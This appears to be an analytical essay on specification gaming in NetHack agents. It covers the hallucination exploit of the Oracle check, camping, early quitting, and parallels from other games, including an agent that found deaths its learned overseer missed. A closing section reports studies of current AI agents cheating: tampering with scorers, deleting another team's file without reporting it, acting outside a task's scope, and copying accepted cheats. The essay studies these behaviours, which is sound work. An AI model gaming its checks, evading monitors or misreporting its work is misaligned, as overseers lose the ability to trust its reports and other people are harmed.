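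Earlier in the game, a weak character will eventually run out of new tiles on the safe floors, and then it gives up no reward by going down. This is the main advantage of scout over the score. Scout may still push an agent downstairs too soon, because the agent often sees a whole room at once on a new floor, while the last corners of an old floor take many steps to find. It should at least reduce starvation from staying on one floor, since an agent that explores also finds more food. ICLR Blogposts gives no figures on descending too soon or on starvation.

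Scout can also be one of several measures. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) reports it alongside experience level, dungeon level and gold. An agent that dives would stand out because it would have a high dungeon level and a low experience level.

### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues replaced the score with a reward based on a language model's preferences. Their method, Motif, gives Meta's Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as a door opening and a character bumping into a wall, and has it choose which is the better sign for the player. A smaller network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The reward for a message is divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the game, so its second appearance brings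 an eighth as much reward as its first. Without this rule, agents got stuck in endless loops, chasing objects they could not use.

Agents trained on this reward alone played sensibly. They killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and even scored higher than agents trained on the score. They killed their own pet in 33 percent of games, compared with 99 percent for the score-trained agents. Killing a pet earns points and stops it from taking kills the character could have had.

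The researchers found a problem when they combined Motif with the NLE's Oracle task. An agent completes this task by getting next to the Oracle, who lives between dungeon levels 5 and 9. Agents trained on the task's reward alone or Motif's reward alone never managed it, but agents trained on the sum of the two succeeded in about 30 percent of games. When the researchers watched those games, however, they saw that the characters almost never left the first floor.

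The agents had found a flaw in the success check. D'Oro's *Wireheading and Misalignment by Composition on NetHack*, a post by one of the paper's lead researchers, explains that the check only looks for the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the character. The check reads the map as the character sees it, and a hallucinating character sees monsters as other random creatures.

The agent therefore stayed on the first floor, sometimes for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Then it let another monster come close instead of attacking it as usual. The monster's appearance kept changing, and when it happened to look like the Oracle, the software marked the task complete.

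With several hundred possible appearances, this would normally take too long for the agent to survive. But pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without using game time, so the agent could stand beside a monster and keep pressing Enter without being attacked.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". An agent trained on the task's reward alone did not learn to survive long enough to find the trick, and one trained on Motif's reward alone had no incentive to look for the Oracle. The agent trained on both had the skill and the incentive to find the trick. Its behavior was also a form of camping, even though the reward was meant to send it at least four floors down.

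The agents' behaviour depended on small details in the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When the researchers reworded them without changing the meaning much, the agents learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. This was a good result for that run, but nobody could have predicted from the instructions which behaviour would result.

The researchers then corrected the check in a new version of the task, "oracle-sober", which counts success only if the character is not hallucinating. Motif's agents could still solve it when trained on both rewards, though less often than the original task. The original success rate had therefore overstated how many agents would do what the task intended.

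Zheng and colleagues nevertheless kept the original task in their later experiments. They acknowledge that agents can hack it and include it for completeness, as a hard problem with a rare reward. Their success rates on it therefore measure how often agents passed the check, whether or not they hacked it. The same flaw could affect any list of achievements that relies on what appears on the screen. A safer check would read the game's internal state to find which monster is next to the character.

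### How agents do now

GPT-6 Astra's win in September 2026 counts as 100 percent on BALROG's scale, so the best result can now be reported as a win, without a substitute measure. Most agents are still far from winning, and researchers continue to compare them by partial progress.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the released games on the BALROG leaderboard reached 20.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra played this game too. It was the best of five games under the benchmark's standard conditions, in which the model sees only its last 16 observations and has no tools. The gap between this game and the win shows how much depends on the software around a model.

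Fox and colleagues improved that software by giving agents a log of everything that had happened, which they could search with code. Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log from one game to the next. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for the same agent without the log. The best first game reached 25.7 percent, and the best game overall reached 40.8 percent.

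These figures count the best of several games, so they favour agents that take risks. All five games in a series used the same random seed, so an agent with a log may have known parts of the dungeon in advance, which a normal NetHack player never does.

*Agent Plasticity* used the in-game score instead and tested only Valkyries. Claude Opus 5.5, which could rewrite its own notes and tools after every ten games, raised its average from about 2,000 points in the first rounds to about 6,000 in the last. The rule-based AutoAscend averaged around twice that with Valkyries in tests by Jeurissen and colleagues.

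Claude Opus 5.5's strategy was to dig down if the character found a digging tool, and otherwise to kill monsters for experience before descending. Its first big jump, to an average of 9,015 points in one round of ten games, came mostly from three games in which it killed monsters first. Digging might have looked better under BALROG's measure.

| Source | Measure | Result | Camping, starvation or reckless descent reported |
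|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | BALROG progress | 25.7% in the best first game, 40.8% in the best game overall | none |
| BALROG leaderboard, as given by Fox and colleagues | BALROG progress | 20.6% in the best game | none |
| *Agent Plasticity* | average in-game score | about 6,000 for Claude Opus 5.5 | reckless descent |
| Henaff and colleagues | in-game score | highest when they added Motif's reward to their own method | none |
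| Onuki and colleagues | average dungeon level | 1.28 | none |

A "none" in the last column doesn't mean that the behaviour was absent, only that the researchers concentrated on other questions.

GPT-5.6 is an example of how hard these results are to compare. In *Agent Plasticity*, a version called GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 points to about 420 over the course of the study, while GPT-5.6 did well by BALROG's measure in the tests by Fox and colleagues. The log and the repeated seed may explain the difference, but the choice of measure could also be responsible. A character that runs down to dungeon level 10 and dies there earns only 450 points for depth, but much more credit from BALROG. Fox and colleagues have released their logs, so readers could check the characters' experience levels when they reached their deepest floor.

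## The same behaviour in other games

Agents in other games have also ended play early, or stayed in one safe place, because their reward favoured it. But behaviour that looks the same can have quite different causes. In this section, a case matches early termination in NetHack if the agent ends a game that is going well because playing on would not improve its result. It matches camping if the agent stays somewhere easy to collect points that keep renewing, instead of moving on.

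### When every second costs points

Designers often subtract a little from an agent's reward at every step so that it learns to finish quickly. If the agent seldom reaches the goal, the penalty can make dying immediately its best option.

Suppose each step costs c and an attempt lasts T steps. The agent reaches the goal, worth G, with probability p. If it fails, it dies and loses d. Its expected reward for making the attempt is

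pG − (1 − p)d − cT

and its reward for dying at once is −d. Dying at once is therefore better when

p(G + d) < cT

With G = 10, d = 1, c = 0.1 and T = 60, an agent that makes the attempt loses 6 points to the time penalty, so it should die at once if its chance of success is below 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent that succeeds half the time scores an average of −1.5 points by trying and −1 by dying immediately.

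These numbers come from a real game, except for the length of 60 seconds, which is an assumption. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, describes a wolf that gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers noticed the wolves getting worse at catching sheep. A wolf had learned to run into a rock and die, because it lost fewer points that way than in a long, failed chase. The story spread on Chinese social media, where many people saw their own burnout in the wolf.

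A wolf that fails to catch a sheep may also run out of time instead of hitting a rock. In that case, the expected score from trying is pG − cT, and crashing is better only when p is below (cT − d)/G, or 0.5 with the same numbers. The penalty for a crash equals the time penalty for ten seconds, so even a wolf with no chance of a catch scores higher by crashing only if it would otherwise run for longer than that. The threshold falls further if a catch ends the game. If successful chases take 20 seconds and failed ones take the full 60, crashing is better only when p is below about 0.36.

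The designers could have removed the incentive in several ways. The table gives the chance of success below which the wolf should crash at once, assuming again that every attempt lasts 60 seconds.

| Rules | If a failed wolf dies anyway | If a failed wolf runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Time penalty of 0.01 per second | 0.05 | crashing never better |
| Crash penalty of 6 | 0.38 | crashing never better |
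| Reward of 100 for a sheep | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Raising the penalty for a crash works well only if the wolf can avoid crashing. If it is likely to crash anyway, a larger penalty makes crashing early and playing on worse by almost the same amount.

One of the designers, known as Sdust, blamed too little training, and according to ChinAI the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more of it. This fits the formula, because p depends on the wolf's skill. A beginner rarely catches anything, so crashing is its best option, but practice can raise p above the threshold. A wolf that always crashes gets no practice at chasing, so more training helps only if it sometimes tries other actions. The newsletter gives no catch rates, so readers can't check how close the wolf was to the threshold.

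Like some NetHack agents, the wolf ended games early, but it gave up because it expected to do badly, whereas they stopped when they were doing well. NetHack's score also has no time penalty, although the competition's shared time limit meant that a long game left less time for others.

### Imitation learning and the sign of the reward

A reward can push an agent to end or prolong an episode even if its designers didn't intend this. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in adversarial imitation learning, a group of methods that train an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so it earns more by acting like the expert.

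Researchers commonly calculate this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. The agent receives nothing after the episode ends, so the first formula gives it a reason to delay finishing and keep collecting rewards, while the second gives it a reason to finish as soon as it can to avoid further penalties.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the delay with a tiny task. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and from there to the goal. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1. The discriminator gives it almost nothing for stepping back, because the expert never does so, but the agent can then repeat the first move and collect its reward again. In their example, the first move earns about 0.30 and the final move about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth

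0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

and the route with one detour is worth about 1.06. An agent that went back and forth forever, without ever reaching the goal, would collect about 15.

The researchers also tested how well an agent could do from the sign of the reward alone. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop without falling over, this agent reached about a third of the expert's reward without seeing any demonstrations. It even outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The constant reward favoured staying upright for as long as possible, and Hopper's own reward includes a bonus for each step the robot survives.

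The same positive formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. A method called AIRL has the opposite problem, in that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Its rewards can be positive or negative, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator can easily tell the unskilled agent from the expert.

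Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by having the discriminator also score the state after an episode ends. If the expert's episodes also end there, the agent receives a reward r at every later step, which is worth γr/(1 − γ) when it finishes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an r of 0.3, this adds 29.7, so the agent no longer gives up reward by finishing. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the task from the same kind of demonstrations.

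These experiments used robots, not game characters, but the agent that steps back and forth behaves much like one that stays on a safe level. Both put off progress to keep collecting small rewards. NetHack's score hardly ever falls during play, so an agent trained on it has a similar reason to prolong the game. A falling score therefore can't explain why agents in 2021 quit early.

### Dying to replay an easy level

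In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote. The bird earns points for eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote, and loses a life if the coyote touches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that trained agents often find, called the "Score Exploit". The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on level 1, and the game sends it back to repeat part of the level.

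Agents take a long time to master level 2, and until then they earn more points by repeating level 1. Losing a life to repeat level 1 is worthwhile if the repeated stretch brings more points than continuing would. A skilled agent would score higher by moving on, but an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets little practice at level 2. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never get stuck in this way.

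The Road Runner agent's behaviour closely resembles camping. The agent stays in an easy early part of the game because it scores poorly in the harder part, just as a weak NetHack character may do better by remaining on the first floor. The Road Runner agent stays there by losing lives, which a NetHack character can't do because it has only one.

#### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a game without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, they counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched the game in slow motion and blocked any action about to kill the bird. They then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and let it take over at normal speed. The agent also received a penalty for each action that the human or the Blocker stopped.

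At first the agent rarely died, and the Blocker prevented the usual version of the exploit. But after 16 million frames the agent found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The researchers presume that the Blocker failed to detect the danger because the bird looked so different in that position. Deaths rose to about one every 500 frames, compared with one every 200 for an agent without an overseer.

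The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. After retraining, deaths fell to about one every 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without an overseer. An agent that plays millions of frames has many chances to come across a kind of death that its overseer doesn't recognise, and the extra points encourage it to repeat any it finds.

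Penalties alone did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave another agent a penalty for dying that was 15,000 points larger than the highest total it could earn in an episode, but did not let the Blocker stop it. No points gained by dying could make up for this penalty, yet the agent never stopped dying completely. In Pong, the researchers traced the same failure to forgetting, because the agent had to repeat its mistakes from time to time to relearn how bad they were. They didn't test this explanation in Road Runner.

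Their training records also show how to tell an exploit from a mistake. Before the agent discovered the corner, its deaths occasionally spiked while its reward fell, so those deaths were probably mistakes. An agent using the exploit dies more often and earns more. The same comparison would be useful in NetHack, where a rise in both starvation and scores during training would suggest that the agent was gaining from a habit that later killed it.

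#### Losing a match while ahead

An agent can also kill itself to end a game it is winning. Laborde's *Yet another Reward Hack* describes a fighting game in which a trained agent gets ahead on points and then beheads itself, which ends the match. The agent officially loses but still receives the reward for winning, because the developer had not foreseen this case.

This case looks more like early termination in NetHack than the others do, because the agent deliberately ends a game that is going well. But the agent may have a different reason, which is to protect its lead. The opponent in a fight can still catch up, whereas points in NetHack are safe once a character has earned them. The evidence is also thin, since Laborde's post is only a few sentences long and doesn't report how often the agent did this or what other rewards it received.

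### Pausing before a loss

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games without being given their rules. Using a short recording of a person playing, the program searches the console's small general memory (2,048 bytes) for groups of bytes whose values tend to rise, such as those that store the score or level number. It treats further rises as progress. To choose its next moves, it tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and keeps the one with the best results.

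The program played Tetris badly. It earned a few points for each piece it placed, so it stacked pieces quickly without fitting them together and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

Murphy had not told the program to avoid losing. It could pause because the human player had pressed the start button in the menus, and the same button pauses the game. It probably used the button because some bytes keep rising during a pause, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. Murphy suggests this explanation for similar behaviour in another game, Bubble Bobble. The program would then score a paused game as slow progress, and so rank it above a lost game.

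In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program. With one life left and monsters close by, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it tried random sequences of moves. When it found a good one, it resumed the game and killed three monsters. In Tetris, no sequence of moves would help once the screen was nearly full, so the program never resumed the game.

In Bubble Bobble, a character that dies reappears in the corner almost immediately. According to Murphy, the program treated dying as a fast way to get there. The same objective therefore led it to waste its earlier lives and to avoid all risk on the last one. Murphy did not want to forbid the start button, and proposed letting the program skip a turn when all its options were bad.

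The Tetris program, which paused the game when it was about to lose, only loosely resembles the agents that quit NetHack games early. Those agents quit with a good score to start the next game, but the Tetris program had no next game to save time for. It is closer to Rog-O-Matic, which quit Rogue when it faced certain death. Quitting saved Rog-O-Matic a tenth of its gold, whereas a Tetris player who loses keeps all the points, so pausing improved only the program's own measure of progress.

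In the NetHack competition, the cut-off for games in which the in-game clock stood still would have made a permanent pause useless.

### Targets that keep coming back

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on this score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and had included the game in an internal set of tests for racing games.

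The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It learned to drive in a large circle and time its turns to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Still, its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could get by finishing the course normally.

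*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains the behaviour as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that every situation has a fixed value and the agent receives the change in value when it moves between them. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. However, the points for targets were part of the game's own score, not rewards that OpenAI had added. The researchers had taken that score as a measure of racing.

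The NetHack score includes both kinds of reward. A character earns the points for each new floor only once, but can keep earning points from the monsters that arrive, just as the boat in CoastRunners can from the targets in the lagoon. CoastRunners is therefore the clearest match outside NetHack for camping.

In CoastRunners, circling scored more points than even a perfectly driven race, whereas camping in NetHack raises the score mainly for weak characters. Training a better player could therefore reduce camping in NetHack, but in CoastRunners it would probably just produce a boat that circles more efficiently. A NetHack character that camps for too long may also starve, while the boat could keep scoring despite fires and collisions.

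OpenAI suggested training agents on demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. But experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues show that some imitation methods reward an agent for going in loops even when every demonstration reaches the goal. OpenAI also proposed having people judge the agent's games, and thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. It also suggested training the agent on many games, so that it would learn that a race is usually meant to be finished. The post reports no tests of these remedies in CoastRunners.

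### Language models that avoid playing or avoid risk

Language models can also fail to play, though not always to gain points. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes four days in June 2026 in which several models tried to beat difficult games without using code or solvers. Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games. An agent based on a DeepSeek model wrote a large collection of "protocols" for playing, but an automated system nudged it six times because it wasn't playing anything.

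The DeepSeek agent avoided every risk of losing, but there is no sign that it did so to protect a score. Its behaviour only resembles early termination, since it had no good result to preserve. AI Digest does not explain the behaviour. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did nothing for most of one day because its computer had frozen, so inactivity alone is weak evidence of an agent's strategy.

*Agent Plasticity* gives a clearer example of avoiding risk. After the early death in which Claude Opus 5.5 had bypassed its own check on risky prayers, the model added a rule to pray only through the control program that makes this check, and it followed the rule nine rounds later. Unlike camping, this caution helps a character survive on any floor and would also help a player trying to win.

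The study gave its agents little reason to stop a good game. Each game had its own limit of two hours of play and 50,000 actions, so time saved in one game couldn't be used in another. The researchers also recorded the highest score reached during each game, so playing on couldn't lower an agent's result, even though NetHack deducts a tenth of a player's gold for dying.

In another experiment, language models trained on NetHack's in-game score went deeper into the dungeon instead of camping on the first floor. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, that received the change in score as their reward. Some agents could use only single keystrokes, some could call ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring and fighting, and some could choose between the two. Over the same number of training updates, the agents with routines gained 7.2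 times as much depth as those with keystrokes alone, and the agents with both gained 8.6 times as much.

When 14 models without this training played with keystrokes alone, most apparently stayed near the surface because they couldn't find their way down, which could easily look like camping. Their average dungeon level was 1.19, compared with 2.88 when they had routines. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of its games with routines and in 3 percent without them.

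New floors also made up a large part of these agents' scores. The average score rose from 84 points with keystrokes to 318 with routines, and the extra depth accounts for about 85 points of that increase, a little over a third. AutoAscend, by contrast, scored far more from kills than from depth. The two trained models had only 264 updates, so they may never have fought well enough to score more by staying on the first floor than by going down. A longer run that recorded the turns spent on each floor could show whether they start staying on the first floor once they can reliably kill what they meet there.

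## Whether this counts as specification gaming

An agent that can't find the stairs and one that avoids them leave similar records, but only the second could be gaming the score. Whether it is depends on how specification gaming is defined and whose intentions count.

### What the definitions require

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that meets the letter of an objective but not its intent. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

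Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, at the other. Move 37 surprised experts and proved pivotal. Both programs found an unusual way to get what their designers had specified, but only AlphaGo's designers had specified what they actually wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

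A formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare policies, meaning complete ways of behaving. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π according to the proxy and J₂(π) its value according to the true goal. The proxy and the goal are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the designers care about.

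Suppose an explorer agent in NetHack has a median score of 3,000 and wins one game in a million, while a camper agent, which stays on safe levels, has a median score of 5,000 and never wins. If the median score is the proxy and the chance of winning is the goal, switching from the explorer to the camper is a hack.

The competition's full ranking rule would rarely correct this flaw. The organisers ranked agents by ascensions first, so an agent could never move up by winning fewer games. But in a test of 4,096 games, the explorer has only a 0.4 percent chance of winning even once. If it wins none, both agents tie at zero wins and the camper comes first.

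A proxy can leave some things out harmlessly. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only two of them, the robot never earns more by doing a worse job overall, but if the reward covers only one, it earns more by cleaning that room than by cleaning the other two. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. NetHack's score covers kills, depth and gold but hardly anything else that a win requires, so it falls far short of that condition.

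Few proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if agents can vary their behaviour freely, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

The simplest version of the argument uses agents that choose at random how to play each game. Suppose an expert has both the highest average score and the highest chance of winning, and an agent that quits immediately gets zero on both measures. A camper, which stays on a safe level, earns half the expert's average score but never wins. An agent that plays like the expert in a quarter of its games and quits the rest gets a quarter of the expert's score and wins. Replacing that agent with the camper doubles the average score but eliminates the wins. A similar mixture exists whenever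 an agent achieves a larger fraction of the expert's result on one measure than on the other.

This proof applies to averages, so it covers the mean score but not the median. It also needs a continuous range of policies. On a finite list, a proxy can differ from the goal without reversing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result, which holds only if the list is varied enough. Two policies are too few, because any measure that scores the explorer and the camper differently either agrees with the goal or reverses it.

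Calling NetHack's score hackable is a weak criticism, because almost any substitute for winning would be hackable too. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". To say that a strategy gamed the score, we need to know what result the organisers intended, and whether the strategy raised the score while making that result worse.

The last of these is the hardest to establish for 2021. No agent won, so any loss of progress towards winning has to be inferred from dungeon depth, which is a poor guide on its own. Claude Opus 5.5's beginner died on dungeon level 11, deeper than nearly all the competition's characters went, but was no closer to a win.

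### Ending games early

The organisers wanted agents that could win, or at least get as far as possible, and an agent that ends a game early gives up the chance to do either. But ending games early raises the median score only if the agent is short of time. Hambro and colleagues do not report which agents were, so the gain is plausible but unconfirmed.

How much depth an agent loses by quitting depends on what its character would have done next. RAPH apparently kept its characters on the first floor anyway, so it probably lost little. The second-placed symbolic agent may have lost more, because the organisers did not list it among the confined agents and the games it stopped were its best ones.

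Ending a game early counts as specification gaming if time was short and the character would otherwise have made progress. If the agent had time to spare, ending early gave up progress without improving the team's ranking, so it was a mistake or excessive caution rather than gaming.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include both an agent's reward and the environment in which it operates. In this sense, the specification that such a team exploited included the time limit as well as the score.

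### Camping before a descent

AutoAscend's rule of staying on the first floor until experience level 8 is much harder to call gaming, because strengthening a weak character first may also have improved the intended result.

Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in reward hacking: the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Camping probably follows a similar curve. A weak character has almost no chance of winning if it leaves the first floor at once, and no chance if it never leaves. Its chance of winning must peak somewhere in between, but its score may keep rising after that. Waiting until the peak is preparation, so it would count as gaming only if the agent stayed longer to collect points.

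Nobody has measured the best experience level at which to stop waiting, and it surely differs between roles. Level 8 is probably too late for a Valkyrie, but the extra wait was inefficient rather than specification gaming, because it barely raised the median score.

The test of NetPlay shows that depth can easily mislead as a measure of progress. With advice to stay near the surface, its characters scored more and went less deep, which looks like a hack, but they also grew stronger and lived longer, so they may have been closer to winning.

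On this evidence, AutoAscend's camping on safe levels was a legitimate strategy that also happened to score well. A version that left those levels earlier, scored less and got more of its characters deep into the dungeon alive would be evidence against this conclusion.

### Never leaving the first floor

The clearest case of specification gaming is an agent that stays on the safe levels permanently. It has no way of deciding to go down, so it does not pursue the stated task, much like the boat in CoastRunners.

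It's less clear how much RAPH gained or lost by staying on safe levels. The NetHack Challenge organisers were certain that camping helped the weakest roles, but they did not compare the same agent with and without it. Camping made winning impossible, but a version of RAPH that used the stairs would almost certainly not have won either. The more important losses were in how deep it went and what the field could learn from it. A team building on RAPH would have had to start by teaching it to go downstairs and survive there.

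RAPH fits the definition of specification gaming best, because the organisers say it stayed on safe levels intentionally and it finished ahead of every other neural entry. This assumes that its hand-written code never sent characters down to deeper levels, and that the team left out descending to protect the score. If the team ran out of time to write a skill for descending, the agent was unfinished rather than an example of specification gaming.

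An agent games a specification only if it does well by that specification and does so because of the behaviour in question. It is unclear whether Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, the other apparently confined agent, was gaming, because its network may never have learned to use the stairs.

### Starvation was a cost, not an exploit

An exploit raises the measured result. In Road Runner, the agent scored more points by dying because it could then repeat an easy level. Starving in NetHack never raised the result, because a character that starves loses every point it would have earned by staying alive.

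Starvation was a danger of staying where food was scarce, and the ranking by median score reflected only part of the harm. Suppose an agent's median is 5,000. If a character starves at 4,000 points when it would otherwise have reached 6,000, the agent has one fewer score in the upper half of its results, which can lower the median. If another starves at 6,000 when it would have reached 9,000, the median stays the same, even though either death ends the character's chance of winning.

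The ranking did penalize agents that ignored food completely. At AutoAscend's rate of scoring, a character that never ate or prayed would starve with only about 500 points. So teams had good reason to keep a character fed until it had a respectable score, but much less reason to plan for the tens of thousands of turns a win might take.

### Were the teams at fault?

The organisers concluded after the competition that score and ascensions are "not always well-aligned" and that their objective might need a rethink.

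The obvious defence of the teams is that they followed a published ranking rule. The organisers' results post supports this defence by describing the goal as beating NetHack or, "failing that", getting as high a score as possible. Read literally, this makes a high score the intended second-best outcome, so a team that got one by staying on safe levels did what the organisers had asked.

Following the rules as written is a defence against a charge of cheating, but not against one of specification gaming, which by definition involves following the letter of the rule. The better defence is that the organisers had several aims. They wanted agents that could cope with any character, and keeping a Tourist alive on the first floor served that aim to some extent. They also hoped for progress towards a win, which camping on safe levels didn't provide. The first ranking criterion expressed that hope,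 but all the entries tied on it.

Another objection is that people, not trained agents, wrote many of the strategies. As far as anyone can tell, neither AutoAscend nor the hand-written part of RAPH exploited a loophole in its programmers' instructions, so if anyone gamed the organisers' scoring, it was the teams.

However, human authorship doesn't rule out specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' examples include a student who copies another's homework, and Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their best applicants to appear more selective. The formal definition depends on the two measures, not on who does the optimising. Skalse and colleagues treat optimisation as any search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward. A team that submits an agent every day, checks its score and keeps the changes that raised it is running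 such a search.

However, the organisers could have prevented this more easily than if a network had learned it in training, because the teams could read announcements. If the organisers had announced a prize for the deepest surviving character, or had said that they would disregard agents that never descended, many teams would have changed their plans the same day. A network in training learns only from its reward, so its designers would have had to change the reward or the game.

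Who decided to avoid the stairs also affects what the case can teach us about AI. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for researchers developing learning algorithms, specification gaming is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. That mostly doesn't apply here. If RAPH's programmers made the decision, it shows their ingenuity rather than the network's. The leading entries of 2021 are good evidence of how people respond to a scoring rule, but we can learn little from them about what training on that rule produces.

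### Cheating by current agents

Many of today's agents are language models that choose their own methods, so a shortcut is more often the agent's own choice than it was in 2021. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
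| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top may be due to chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

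One of the scenarios has the same structure as the NetHack problem. Someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, then finishes without filing a report. This frees up space but makes the store less useful. An observer can see both effects in a single run, but has to infer the loss of progress in NetHack.

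But Gray Swan's measure also covers behaviour with no counterpart in the competition. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only undermining the goal resembles camping or early termination. The competition's sealed containers prevented tampering with the scores, and the teams crossed no boundary. The headline rates combine all three, so they don't show how common undermining the goal is.

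The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition, which covers only actions that are outside a task's scope or prohibited by its rules. Under this definition, the NetHack teams did not cheat. Every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted such actions some of the time, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

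*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the argument about published rules. Vaid told teams of AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, much as the competition's organisers told entrants how they would rank them. In the first round, before the agents could see any teammate's work, 33 percent cheated. So most agents did not treat the acceptance rule as permission to ignore the task. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too.

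The cheating also carried over to other work. On a new problem, with no teammates' submissions to look at, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. By contrast, a hand-written rule that keeps a NetHack character on the first floor doesn't change anything else the program does.
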